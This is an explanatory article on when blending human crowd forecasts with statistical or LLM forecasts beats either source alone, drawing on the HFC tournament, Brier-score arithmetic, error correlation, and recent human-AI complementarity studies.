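# When combining human crowd forecasts with statistical model forecasts beats either alone

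## Crowds, models and how their forecasts are compared

Crowd forecasts and statistical model forecasts are two common ways to predict events such as an election, a commodity price or next month's count of flu cases. A crowd forecast merges the forecasts of many people, by averaging them, by weighting some people more than others, or by letting everyone trade on a market. A statistical model forecast comes from running a fixed procedure over recorded data, such as a formula that extends a price series by a month. A hybrid forecast uses both human judgement and a model's output. The simplest hybrid is a blend, a weighted average of the crowd's forecast and the model's. Blending can improve accuracy when the two sources are wrong on different occasions, but it can also pull a good forecast towards a bad one. Much of the research on hybrids is about working out which will happen.

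Research on combining human and statistical forecasts grew out of an older argument about which to trust. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of such comparisons found statistical methods outperformed mental health practitioners, but it finds no universal winner across forecasting as a whole. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, in which research teams competed to get accurate geopolitical forecasts out of crowds. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team at the University of Pennsylvania beat the benchmark methods by more than 50%, according to *HFC Proposers' Day* (Goldstein, 2016), the slides that introduced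 IARPA's next programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC). In the slides, Seth Goldstein, the HFC programme manager, noted that researchers had compared judgement with statistics at length but had done little on how best to combine them. HFC ran from 2017 to 2020 to address that question. IARPA planned more than three times as many questions a year as in ACE, partly to force teams to ration their human forecasters and leave some of the work to machines.

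### A petrol price and a prime minister

Two questions from the HFC illustrate the information available to crowds and models. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one about the price of gasoline in Nairobi in November 2019. It opened on 4 September 2019 and closed on 29 November, and the organisers were to take the answer from a Famine Early Warning Systems Network price table. It is therefore a structured question, meaning that its answer comes from a recorded data series with a usable history.

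A person could bring a lot of relevant knowledge to forecasting Kenyan petrol prices. Kenya's energy regulator sets a maximum pump price in the middle of each month, and HapaKenya's *The price of petrol, diesel increases by KSh 0.28 and KSh 2.44* (2019) lists what went into the September figure, including the landed cost of imported fuel, value added tax at 8% and a newly adjusted excise duty. Anyone who knew this could watch import costs and guess at the next announcement. Then drones attacked two Saudi oil facilities, and petrol was expected to go up. The regulator instead cut the Nairobi price in October by 4.76 shillings, from 112.81 to 108.05 a litre, according to The Star's *Petrol price down by Sh4.76 in latest review* (2019), so following the news could have made a forecast worse. The price went back up to 110.59 in mid-November, judging by the size of the December cut in The Standard's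 *Motorists get slight price reprieve in festive season*.

The other question, from *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020), was whether Theresa May would leave office as British prime minister between 6 December 2018 and 15 January 2019. She did not. This question is unstructured, meaning that no data series will yield the answer and people have to judge it from news, analogy or knowledge of the case. Forecasters could follow the fight over her Brexit deal and the confidence vote among Conservative MPs, which she won on 12 December.

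A statistician also has some data to work with. Fourteen prime ministers left office between 1945 and December 2018, about one every five years, so a random 40-day window would include a departure about 2% of the time. This is a base rate, the frequency of such events in the past. It is a decent starting point, but it leaves out the circumstances that made the question worth asking at the time.

### Merging people's forecasts

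*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why crowds forecast well. People hold different pieces of information, and a merged forecast can reflect all of them. People's judgements are also noisy, and independent noise cancels out.

A numerical example illustrates the second reason. Suppose a hundred people guess the Nairobi price and each is typically off by 5 shillings. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by 5/√100, or half a shilling. Now suppose they all read the same stories about Saudi oil, so that any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2. For *n* people with typical error *s* and correlation *r*, the average is typically off by *s*√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*), or 2.3 shillings here. A thousand people would only bring that down to 2.2. Adding more people cannot remove the error they share, but adding a model can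 reduce it if the model makes different mistakes.

In a prediction poll, each person states a probability and gets a score once the outcome is known, and an algorithm combines the probabilities. If one person gives 40% and another 10%, the plain average is 25%. The better algorithms in ACE also dropped stale forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and extremized the result, moving it closer to 0 or 1 to correct for the caution that averaging produces. Extremizing turns a probability *p* into *p*ᵃ/(*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ). With *a* = 1.5, the value Atanasov and colleagues used for their ordinary teams, 25% becomes 16%.

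In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay a set amount, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of $0.30 corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%. A trader who puts the chance at 40% has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, so trading combines people's forecasts as the algorithm does in a poll. Markets work less well when few people trade, so some use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by formula after each purchase.

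*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared prediction markets with polls in a randomised study of more than 2,400 people and 261 events. Market prices beat the plain average of a poll, but team polls combined with a good algorithm beat the market. On 136 later questions, Atanasov and colleagues found markets and team polls statistically tied. Who was forecasting mattered more than the method, as small crowds of proven top forecasters had error scores about 21% lower than crowds three times their size. A crowd can therefore be a weak benchmark or a very strong one, and a hybrid that beats the plain average of casual forecasters may still lose to a well-run poll of good ones.

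### Extending a data series

Most of the models in this literature are time-series models, which forecast a quantity only from its own past values. After the October cut, the last three price caps in Nairobi were 112.53, 112.81 and 108.05 shillings. These three numbers are enough to illustrate the procedures, though far too few to fit a real model.

Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* describes the two extremes. Averaging the whole history gives a forecast of 111.13, and repeating the latest value gives 108.05. The second method, called the random walk forecast, suits a series whose next move is as likely to be up as down.

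Exponential smoothing sits in between. It corrects the previous forecast by a fraction of its error. Gerbing, in *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, describes the result as a weighted average of past values. For example, with a September forecast of 112.53 and a fraction of 0.3, the September price was 0.28 above the forecast, so the October forecast is 112.53 + 0.3 × 0.28 = 112.61. The October price was 4.56 below that, so the November forecast drops by 0.3 × 4.56, to 111.24. More complex versions also account for trend and seasonality.

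ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, models the changes in a series when the series has no stable level. OTexts' textbook chapter *ARIMA models* describes the steps. Differencing first replaces the prices with their month-to-month changes. The model then forecasts the next change as a weighted sum of recent changes and recent forecast errors, with weights that software estimates from the series. If the only term is the last change, with a weight of 0.3, October's fall of 4.76 implies a further fall of 1.43, to a price of 106.62.

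The cap from mid-November was 110.59, so in this toy example the average of the whole history happens to come closest, with smoothing just behind. With a smoothing fraction of 0.4 instead of 0.3, smoothing would have given 110.81 and come first. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, write that simple procedures like these have held up well against newer ones because they are less prone to overfitting, or mistaking past noise for a pattern. They add that these procedures are also useful in combinations.

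HFC questions asked for probabilities over two to five possible answers, so a model needs a spread as well as a central value. Suppose the random walk forecast is 108.05 and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 shillings. The model's probability for "more than 110" is then the share of the curve above 110, which is 26%. This calculation doesn't use the tax rules or the Saudi attack. Leaving out the attack helped in early October, when the random walk forecast was 112.81, already 4.76 too high. Anyone who raised that forecast to account for the attack had a larger error.

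### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened, and lower is better. Each possible answer counts as 1 if it came true and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the forecast probabilities. If someone gave May a 10% chance of leaving and she stayed, "leaves" contributes (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 and "stays" contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, for a score of 0.02. If she had left, the same forecast would have scored 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, because squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately.

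This version runs from 0 to 2. Many studies of yes/no questions count only one of the two terms, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. The two terms are always equal, because raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so scores on the 0-to-2 scale are exactly double. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 on the 0-to-2 scale and 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. The two scales are easy to confuse. Goldstein gives ACE's Brier score as about 0.15 and translates it into an average probability of about 72% for events that happened. This is correct on the 0-to-2 scale, where 2 × 0.28² is 0.157, but on the 0-to-1 scale a score of 0.15 would correspond to only 61%.

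Spreading probability evenly over *C* possible answers, the benchmark for ignorance, scores (*C* − 1)/*C*, so the benchmark rises from 0.5 for two answers to 0.8 for five. For ordered answers, such as price ranges, the tournaments used a variant of the score that penalizes near misses less. With five ranges, putting all the probability on a range next to the correct one scores 0.5, and putting it all two ranges away scores 1. The ordinary formula gives 2 in both cases.

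An average Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. It is easy to score close to zero on questions about whether secure leaders will be gone in six weeks. Huang and colleagues report a score of 0.251 (on a 0-to-2 scale) for their aggregation method on 375 questions, and 0.290 for the same method on the subset that had both human and model forecasts. This difference doesn't mean the method got worse, because the two averages cover different sets of questions. Scores also depend on timing, since forecasts improve as the closing date approaches. A fair comparison therefore scores both forecasters on the same questions on the same days. When people have answered different questions, researchers can adjust for difficulty, as Benjamin and colleagues did by rescaling the scores on each question to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

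### Better than what?

A study can compare a hybrid forecast with the crowd's forecast, the model's, or whichever of the two was more accurate. Only the last comparison shows whether combining beat either alone, and many headline results use one of the other two.

Huang and colleagues ran their aggregation method on human forecasts only, on model forecasts only, and on both, first with and then without labels showing which forecaster made each forecast. They give the results for all three in an appendix, using the same set of questions and the 0-to-2 scale.

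| Input | With forecaster labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.297 | 0.303 |
| Models only | 0.318 | 0.319 |
| People and models | 0.290 | 0.303 |

With labels, the hybrid beat the models by 0.028 and the people by 0.007. The comparison with the people matters more because they were the better source, and that margin is small. Without labels, the hybrid still beat the models comfortably but only tied with the people, so comparing it with the models alone would not show whether it improved on the better source.

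In the HFC's official test, IARPA measured each team against a human-only benchmark similar to ACE's, so a win doesn't show whether the models alone would have done as well. Some comparisons are even less demanding. Goldstein cites work by Andreas Graefe, J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues, who averaged polls, econometric models and expert predictions for US presidential elections from 1992 to 2008. They cut the error by about 40% compared with a typical single component, which is easier to beat than the best one.

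A hybrid that consistently comes close to the better source is useful as insurance, because nobody knows beforehand which source will be better. Showing that a hybrid does this requires different evidence from showing that it beats both sources.

### Where people and models meet

A study can combine human and model forecasts by showing people the model's forecast before they make their own, by aggregating the two sets of forecasts, or by using a market. The choice affects accuracy and what the study can measure.

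When people see a model's output before they forecast, they decide for themselves how far to follow it. SAGE, the hybrid system built for the HFC by a team led from the University of Southern California, showed some of its forecasters an ARIMA projection next to the price history. A forecaster who knows about a tax change can correct the projection. But if everyone relies on the same projection, their errors become more alike, and averaging their forecasts helps less. Showing forecasters the model's output also leaves no crowd forecast made without it for comparison, so the HFC needed a separate control group that saw no model output.

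When forecasts are combined at the aggregation stage, people forecast without the model and an algorithm then blends their forecasts with the model's. Because the two sources stay separate, a researcher can score the crowd, the model and the blend on the same questions. SAGE did this too, but some of its human forecasts came from people who had already seen a model forecast.

A model can take part in a market through a program that buys when the price is below the model's probability and sells when it is above. Goldstein cites a 2003 study by Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt in which people traded alongside such programs in an experimental financial market. The mixed markets were more efficient than all-human ones when the people knew that programs were trading, and less efficient when they didn't.

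## The arithmetic that decides whether a blend wins

Whether a blend can beat both of its sources depends on their accuracy gap and their disagreement. The accuracy gap is the difference between the sources' average Brier scores. The disagreement, *D*, is the average squared difference between their forecasts on the same questions. If the crowd forecast for an event is 30% and the model forecast is 10%, the squared difference for that question is 0.2² = 0.04. These figures use the 0-to-1 Brier scale; on the 0-to-2 scale, the scores and *D* all double, so the conclusions stay the same.

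Suppose the crowd gives an event a 30% chance and the model gives it 10%, so a blend with equal weights gives 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the crowd's squared error is 0.09 and the model's is 0.01, an average of 0.05, while the blend's is 0.04. If the event happens, the errors are 0.49 for the crowd and 0.81 for the model, an average of 0.65, and 0.64 for the blend. Whatever the outcome, the blend's error is lower than the average by a quarter of the squared difference between the two forecasts, which is 0.01 here.

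Unequal weights work the same way. For a blend with weight *w* on source 1 and 1 − *w* on source 2, the average Brier score is

*B*(*w*) = *w*·*B*₁ + (1 − *w*)·*B*₂ − *w*(1 − *w*)·*D*

To prove the formula, let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the two sources' errors on a question, meaning forecast minus outcome. The blend's error is *we*₁ + (1 − *w*)*e*₂, and its square is *w*²*e*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*e*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*e*₁*e*₂. The outcome cancels in *e*₁ − *e*₂, leaving the difference between the forecasts, *d*. Squaring *d* and rearranging gives 2*e*₁*e*₂ = *e*₁² + *e*₂² − *d*². Substituting this leaves *we*₁² + (1 − *w*)*e*₂² − *w*(1 − *w*)*d*², and averaging over questions gives the formula.

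Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit this identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby on neural networks. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the identity for any number of sources. It holds exactly on any set of questions, even if the forecasts are biased.

Under the Brier score, which measures squared error, a blend always beats the weighted average of its sources' scores when the sources disagree. Beating the better source is harder. On a single yes/no question it is impossible, because the blend lies between the two forecasts and the outcome is 0 or 1, so one source is always at least as close. A blend can beat both sources only over several questions, when each source is closer on some of them. For example, suppose the crowd gives two events 10% and 50%, the model gives them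 50% and 10%, and neither event happens. Each source averages 0.13, while an equal-weight blend gives 30% both times and scores 0.09, which is better because lower scores mean less error.

### How big a gap a blend can overcome

Let source 1 be the better one and call the accuracy gap *G* = *B*₂ − *B*₁. Subtracting *B*₁ from both sides of the identity gives

*B*(*w*) − *B*₁ = (1 − *w*)(*G* − *wD*)

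The blend beats the better source when this is negative, which requires *w* to be larger than *G*/*D*. Because *w* is below 1 in any blend, some blend beats both sources exactly when the accuracy gap *G* is smaller than the disagreement *D*. An equal-weight average has *w* = 1/2, so it beats both only when *G* is smaller than *D*/2.

The best weight on source 1 is *w* = 1/2 + *G*/(2*D*). It is 1/2 when the sources are equally accurate and rises to 1 when the gap *G* equals *D*. At this weight, the blend beats the better source by (*D* − *G*)²/(4*D*).

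The table gives the blend's score at two levels of disagreement for a crowd that scores 0.16 and a model that scores 0.20, a gap of 0.04.

| Weight on the model | *D* = 0.08 | *D* = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (crowd alone) | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 10% | 0.157 | 0.161 |
| 25% | 0.155 | 0.164 |
| 50% | 0.160 | 0.173 |
| 75% | 0.175 | 0.184 |
| 100% (model alone) | 0.200 | 0.200 |

With *D* = 0.08, equal weights only tie with the crowd, because the gap is exactly half of *D*. The best blend gives the model a quarter of the weight and scores 0.155. With *D* = 0.03, the gap is larger than the disagreement, so any weight on the model makes the forecast worse. The two cases may not look very different to someone reading the forecasts, since the sources are typically 28 percentage points apart in the first (the square root of 0.08) and 17 in the second.

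Anyone with both sets of forecasts can calculate *D* before any questions close, whereas measuring the accuracy gap requires outcomes. *D* also limits the gain from blending, because even when the two sources are equally accurate, a blend can't beat them by more than *D*/4. If a crowd and a model typically differ by 10 percentage points, *D* is 0.01 and the best possible blend gains 0.0025, which is hardly worth the trouble.

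When the gap is larger than *D*, the formula for the best weights gives the better source a weight above 1 and the weaker source a negative weight. In the *D* = 0.03 case, the model's weight is −17%, so the combined forecast moves away from the model. If the crowd gives 30% and the model 10%, the combined forecast is about 33%. Using this weight would improve on the crowd's score by less than 0.001. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, find that negative weights appear when highly correlated forecasts of similar accuracy are combined, and that the estimated weights are then very uncertain. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero.

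### Error correlation

An older version of the same result uses the error correlation, which measures how much two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, traces this version to a 1969 paper in which Bates and Granger looked for the weights that minimize the error variance of a combination of two forecasts. They assumed that both forecasts were unbiased (their errors average to zero) and that the size of their errors was stable over time.

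Under those assumptions a source's average squared error is the square of its error spread, or standard deviation. Write *s*₁ for the smaller spread, *s*₂ for the larger and *r* for the correlation between the errors. The disagreement is then *s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*rs*₁*s*₂. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives the special case of two equally accurate sources. Putting this expression into the condition *G* < *D* and cancelling terms leaves

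*r* < *s*₁/*s*₂

The weaker source should get a positive weight only if the correlation between the two sources' errors is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. Suppose a crowd's forecasts of the Nairobi petrol price are typically off by 4 shillings and a model's by 5, a ratio of 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8 or more, the model should get no weight. At a correlation of 0.5, the best blend gives the model 29% of the weight and is typically off by 3.8 shillings. At a correlation of zero, the model gets 39% and the typical error drops to 3.1 shillings.

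*COMBINATION OF FORECASTS*, a set of university lecture notes, derives the best weight for a company with one sales forecast from its econometrics group and another from its regional sales managers. According to the notes, combining the forecasts can help even if their errors aren't negatively correlated, though a negative correlation would be better. The notes also show that equally accurate sources should get equal weights whatever the correlation, which affects only how much the blend gains.

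On yes/no questions, two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated, because each error is a forecast minus the same 0 or 1. For example, two forecasters who know nothing about a series of coin flips might independently pick numbers scattered around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, because both are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Averaging their forecasts would still improve their score from 0.29 to 0.27. A correlation that high would rule out most blends of price forecasts, but a blend can still help on yes/no questions if the two sources are about equally accurate. It is safer to compare *G* with *D* directly.

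Disagreement also helps only if it carries information. Adding random noise to the model's forecasts raises *D*, but it raises the model's Brier score by the same amount, so *D* − *G* stays the same and the best possible gain, (*D* − *G*)²/(4*D*), shrinks. In the example with *D* = 0.08, noise that raised the model's score from 0.20 to 0.24 would cut the gain from 0.005 to 0.003.

Zellner and colleagues describe research on contests that reward the most accurate forecaster. These contests give people a reason to shift their forecasts away from what they believe and towards information that only they hold. The individual forecasts become less honest but also less correlated, which can improve the combined forecast.

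Aitchison and colleagues measured how much a dissenting source helps when combining forecasts from large language models (LLMs). These are AI models trained on text that can forecast by reading and reasoning about news. Using 113 yes/no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, they tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best combination took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

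Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but removing it lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could stand in for the other. Aitchison and colleagues picked the best team and scored it on the same 113 questions, and they reported no confidence intervals. They consider the ranking of these drops more reliable than their exact sizes. All five forecasters were LLMs, so the result concerns the value of disagreement in general, not combinations of people and statistical models.

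### What the identity leaves out

The best weight depends on the accuracy gap on future questions, which nobody knows. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the weight from past questions, and the estimate can be wrong. By the identity, a blend scores worse than the best blend by *D* times the square of the error in its weight. With *D* = 0.08, an error of 0.25 worsens the score by 0.005, which is the entire gain in the example above.

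Misses of that size are easy to make. Suppose a researcher estimates the gap in the same example from 50 past questions, and the size of the disagreement on a question is unrelated to how wrong the two sources are overall. The standard error of the measured gap is then about 0.03, nearly as large as the gap itself, so the estimated weight is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The expected loss from this uncertainty is 0.003, more than half of what the best blend could gain. With 500 questions, the loss would fall to about 0.0003.

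Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, reports that simple combinations that ignore error correlations often beat more refined schemes that try to estimate the best weights. The usual explanation is estimation error. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, points out that this explanation holds only if the best weights have little theoretical advantage over a plain average. For two sources, the identity puts that advantage at *G*²/(4*D*). If the gap *G* is a quarter of the disagreement *D*, the advantage is only *D*/64, which a small estimation error can cancel.

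The identity also applies only when the probabilities are averaged directly. A common alternative is to average the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and convert the result back to a probability. If one source gives 1% and the other 50%, the plain average is 25.5% but the log-odds average is about 9%, because 1% is very far from 50% in log-odds. If the event happens, the two sources have Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.25, which average 0.62. The log-odds average scores 0.83, which is worse than the average of the sources' scores, and this can never happen with a plain average.

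A similar identity holds for log-odds averaging when the Brier score is replaced by the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The combined forecast's log score is the weighted average of the sources' scores minus a term that depends only on the two forecasts. For forecasts *p*₁ and *p*₂, the term is −log[*p*₁ʷ*p*₂¹⁻ʷ + (1 − *p*₁)ʷ(1 − *p*₂)¹⁻ʷ], which is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) treats such identities for losses in general. The choice between the two kinds of average also depends on assumptions about how the forecasts arose. Bordley (1982) used a general Bayesian approach to derive Bates and Granger's weights in some special cases and a geometric average, which is closely related to log-odds averaging, in others.

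### Not knowing how good the machine is

Someone using a new AI system may have no record of past forecasts to base estimates on. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) analyses this situation with a mathematical model in which a person and a machine each receive a noisy signal about some true quantity. The person knows how good their own signal is and can see how closely the machine's output follows their own view, since asking an LLM for more forecasts is cheap. But they know only a range of possible values for how closely the machine's output follows the truth, because outcomes are slow or expensive to get.

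Byun and Wilder ask when the person can add some multiple of the machine's signal to their own forecast and be sure of a smaller expected squared error across that whole range. Proposition 3.6 gives the exact condition for a positive multiple:

γ < δ · Var(φ_H | θ)/Var(φ_H)

Here θ is the truth and φ_H is the person's signal, scaled so that it is already their best forecast. δ is the lowest covariance the person considers possible between the machine's signal and the truth, and γ is the highest possible covariance between the two errors. The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in the person's signal that is noise. If the condition holds, the largest improvement the person can count on is the squared difference between the two sides, divided by the variance of the machine's signal.

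For example, suppose the truth and the machine's signal both have a variance of 1, and 40% of the variation in the person's signal is noise. The person's expected squared error alone is then 0.40. If δ is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.20. With unrelated errors (γ = 0), using the machine is guaranteed to reduce the error to 0.36 or lower. With γ = 0.1, the guarantee is only 0.39 or lower, and with γ = 0.2, there is no guaranteed improvement. If the machine were more accurate or the person less accurate, improvement would still be guaranteed at higher levels of shared error.

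If the person knew exactly how good the machine was, almost any new information in its signal would help, even if their errors were positively correlated. The condition is strict because it has to guarantee an improvement. Someone willing to accept a likely improvement could use the machine in many cases where Proposition 3.6 doesn't guarantee one. Byun and Wilder compare the combination only with the person alone, so satisfying the condition doesn't mean that the combination would beat the machine.

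They then measured error correlations in two datasets. In the first, a benchmark called ForecastBench, people and LLMs answer the same questions, drawn from data series and prediction markets. On 181 of these questions, the errors of expert forecasters and OpenAI's GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.963. The correlation was 0.216 in the second dataset, where people and LLMs had predicted the effect sizes in 43 survey experiments from a programme called TESS. Part of the difference may be because the ForecastBench questions had yes/no outcomes, which push up error correlations, while the TESS effects were quantities.

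Byun and Wilder tried to reduce the overlap by changing the prompt. On ForecastBench, telling GPT-5 to make an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters lowered the correlation to 0.498. Four other prompts, including one to correct for likely human error and one to avoid the reasoning people had given, raised it slightly, to between 0.966 and 0.995. Across 12 prompt-dataset pairs, the only negative correlation was −0.338, from the contrarian prompt on TESS.

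The gains were small. On ForecastBench, the recalibrated human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.154, and combining them with the LLM's forecasts left this unchanged except with the contrarian prompt, which lowered it to 0.153. On TESS, the combination improved on the human forecasts by about 3% with the ordinary prompt and 6% with the contrarian one.

In the ForecastBench figures, though, the experts' mean squared error before recalibration was 0.514, about twice what they would have got by answering 50% every time. The LLM's error fell from 0.451 to 0.216 when the prompt asked it to be unreasonable. One would not expect either result from competent forecasters, so the positive sign of the correlation is more credible than its size.

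Byun and Wilder also tested whether weights fitted on some topics work on others. They fitted one combination on all topics but one and another on the remaining topic, then compared their errors on that remaining topic. For ForecastBench questions about closing prices, the weights from other topics did better, with an error of 0.178 against 0.343, perhaps because they were fitted on more data. For TESS experiments on attitudes to immigration, the weights from other topics had about six times the error of the topic's own weights. A long record therefore isn't enough to set the weights if the next questions are of a different kind.

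### A second person as tiebreaker

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to combine human and machine answers to yes-or-no questions without the probabilities and weight that a blend needs. A person and a machine decide independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. The result differs from the machine's answer only when both people disagree with it.

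If each person is right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *m*, and all of them err independently, the tree is right with probability *p*² + 2*pm*(1 − *p*). With people at 70% and the machine at 75%, the tree is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. The tree uses an average of 1.4 people per question, while the vote uses 2.4 if the third person answers only when the first two disagree.

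The tree beats the three-person vote whenever the machine is more accurate than a single person, as long as people are better than chance. It beats the machine when two people who agree are more likely to be right than the machine is, or *m* < *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). If people are right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the tree beats both when the machine's accuracy is between 70% and 84%.

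Correlated errors shrink that range. If the second person always agrees with the first, the tree returns the first person's answer, and a machine more accurate than that person would do better alone. Berger and colleagues find that the tree cannot beat both the vote and the machine when people's decisions are highly correlated with each other and with the machine's.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on six existing datasets, two of them about forecasting. They took 1,055 forecasts from the HFC, made by 111 people on 52 two-outcome questions at least a week before the answer was due, and counted probabilities above 50% as a yes and those below as a no. The forecasters had seen data and news articles but no model forecasts. The machine was the time-series ensemble that had done best in the competition. The tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority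 vote and used 28% fewer human decisions.

On ForecastBench, with 422 questions and 500 people, the tree beat the majority vote by 4.5 points. The machine forecasts came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions taken from prediction markets, this version also received the current market forecast, so it already had some access to a crowd.

The machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. Berger and colleagues had set the machine's cut-off between yes and no at the level that suited the tree best, but choosing it on separate questions gave similar results. In the HFC data, people agreed with each other far more than with the machine, by a median of 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A second person therefore added little to the first, and two people overruling the machine was weaker evidence than if their errors had been independent. Larger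 crowds had the same problem, and the tree beat a majority vote of 15 people in every dataset.

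## The Hybrid Forecasting Competition: what the largest trial found

The HFC tested hybrid forecasting on live questions in two trials. The larger ran from April to November 2019, with 398 questions and 1,085 paid forecasters. SAGE's best method scored about 10% better than the best method using a crowd that had no charts or model forecasts. Adding model forecasts to the final blend explains little of that margin, though models also influenced the people whose forecasts were blended. The trial had no group that used models alone.

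### How the 2019 trial worked

The forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. Benjamin and colleagues report that they earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts, and that the most accurate could also win prizes. SAGE had 547 of them. The other 538 were a control group on a separate platform, run by the programme's test team, that had no historical charts or model forecasts. On SAGE, everyone could see a chart if the question had a suitable data series, and about two-thirds could also see a model's forecast. Only 177 of the 398 questions had a chart or a model forecast.

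*SAGE* (Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a structured question from the platform, about the closing price of Japan's Nikkei 225 share index, and an unstructured one, about a military attack by or on Pakistan. Questions in the 2019 trial stayed open for two weeks to eight months, and for 87 days on average. About half had two possible answers and the rest had up to five.

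The models had to run automatically. Teams could fix bugs but could not choose or tune a model by hand for a particular question. Some new data sources arrived only a couple of hours before forecasters saw the questions that depended on them. The trial therefore tested general-purpose models that took little work per question, and a specialist with time to study one series might have built a better model for it.

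Each team could enter up to 40 official forecasting methods and 60 experimental ones. Every method had to forecast every open question every day. The testers calculated a Brier score for each day, averaged it over the days a question was open, and then averaged across questions. Averaging over days rewards getting the answer right early. If a method missed a day, the testers used its previous forecast, and if it never answered a question, it got the score for a forecast that gave every possible answer equal probability.

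### A gain of 10%

These are the best scores on each side, on the 0-to-2 scale:

| | Best official method | Best experimental method |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.3398 | 0.3325 |
| SAGE | 0.3065 | 0.3052 |

SAGE's official margin of 0.0333 is 9.8% of the control's score. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, a summary of the programme, likewise reports a 10% increase in accuracy over the human-only baseline. The margin among experimental methods was 8.2%. On a yes/no question, a forecaster would get the control's official score by giving the correct answer a probability of about 59%, and SAGE's by giving it about 61%.

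Benjamin and colleagues also report the official margin as a Cohen's *d* of 0.126. Cohen's *d* is the difference in averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and by convention even 0.2 is small. They give no confidence interval, but the reported *d* implies a spread of about 0.26. With that spread, the margin over the 398 questions would be 1.8 standard errors if the two systems' scores were uncorrelated, and about 4 if their correlation were 0.8. The correlation was probably high, because both systems answered the same questions and used many of the same human forecasts, so luck with the questions is unlikely to explain the whole margin.

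### Where the gain came from

Benjamin and colleagues ran a backcast to find out which parts of SAGE mattered, recalculating the season's forecasts with the parts added one at a time. They reported rounded figures for each step, so the scores here are approximate.

| What went into the forecast | Score | Share of the gain so far |
|---|---|---|
| Control forecasts, best control method | 0.340 | 0% |
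| Control forecasts, SAGE's aggregation method | 0.330 | 31% |
| Control and SAGE people's forecasts, SAGE's method | 0.308 | 97% |
| The same, plus model forecasts | 0.307 | 100% |

Nearly a third of the gain came from merging the control group's forecasts differently, without using any machine forecasts. The main difference was that SAGE's method extremized less, especially early in the season. Extremizing makes a forecast worse when the crowd's average is already about right. For example, if events that a crowd puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, extremizing with an exponent of 1.5 moves the forecast to 78% and worsens the expected score by 0.013, which is more than the gain from changing the merging method.

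Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own users produced about two-thirds of the gain, more than any other step. This step is also the hardest to interpret, because it roughly doubled the number of people, and the new people had charts, training and, in many cases, a model's forecast. About 66% of the forecasts on SAGE came from people in the groups that could see model forecasts where these existed. The human forecasts therefore already partly reflected the models before the last step, which measures only what the models add beyond that influence.

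The models' share of the gain therefore can't be put at 3%. If seeing a model's forecast did people no harm, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 69%, and the backcast can't narrow that range. The share also depends on the order of the steps. The winning method gave a model the weight of only a few people, so a model would probably have made more difference if Benjamin and colleagues had added it to the control forecasts before doubling the crowd.

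After adjustment for question difficulty, the control group's mean score was slightly better than that of any group on SAGE, so SAGE's users were not better forecasters on average. Adding more people of the same kind to a crowd of hundreds also does little, because it can't remove the errors they share. The more likely explanations are that SAGE's most skilled users, who got extra weight, were especially good, or that its users made different mistakes from the control group's. Charts and model forecasts could have contributed to both.

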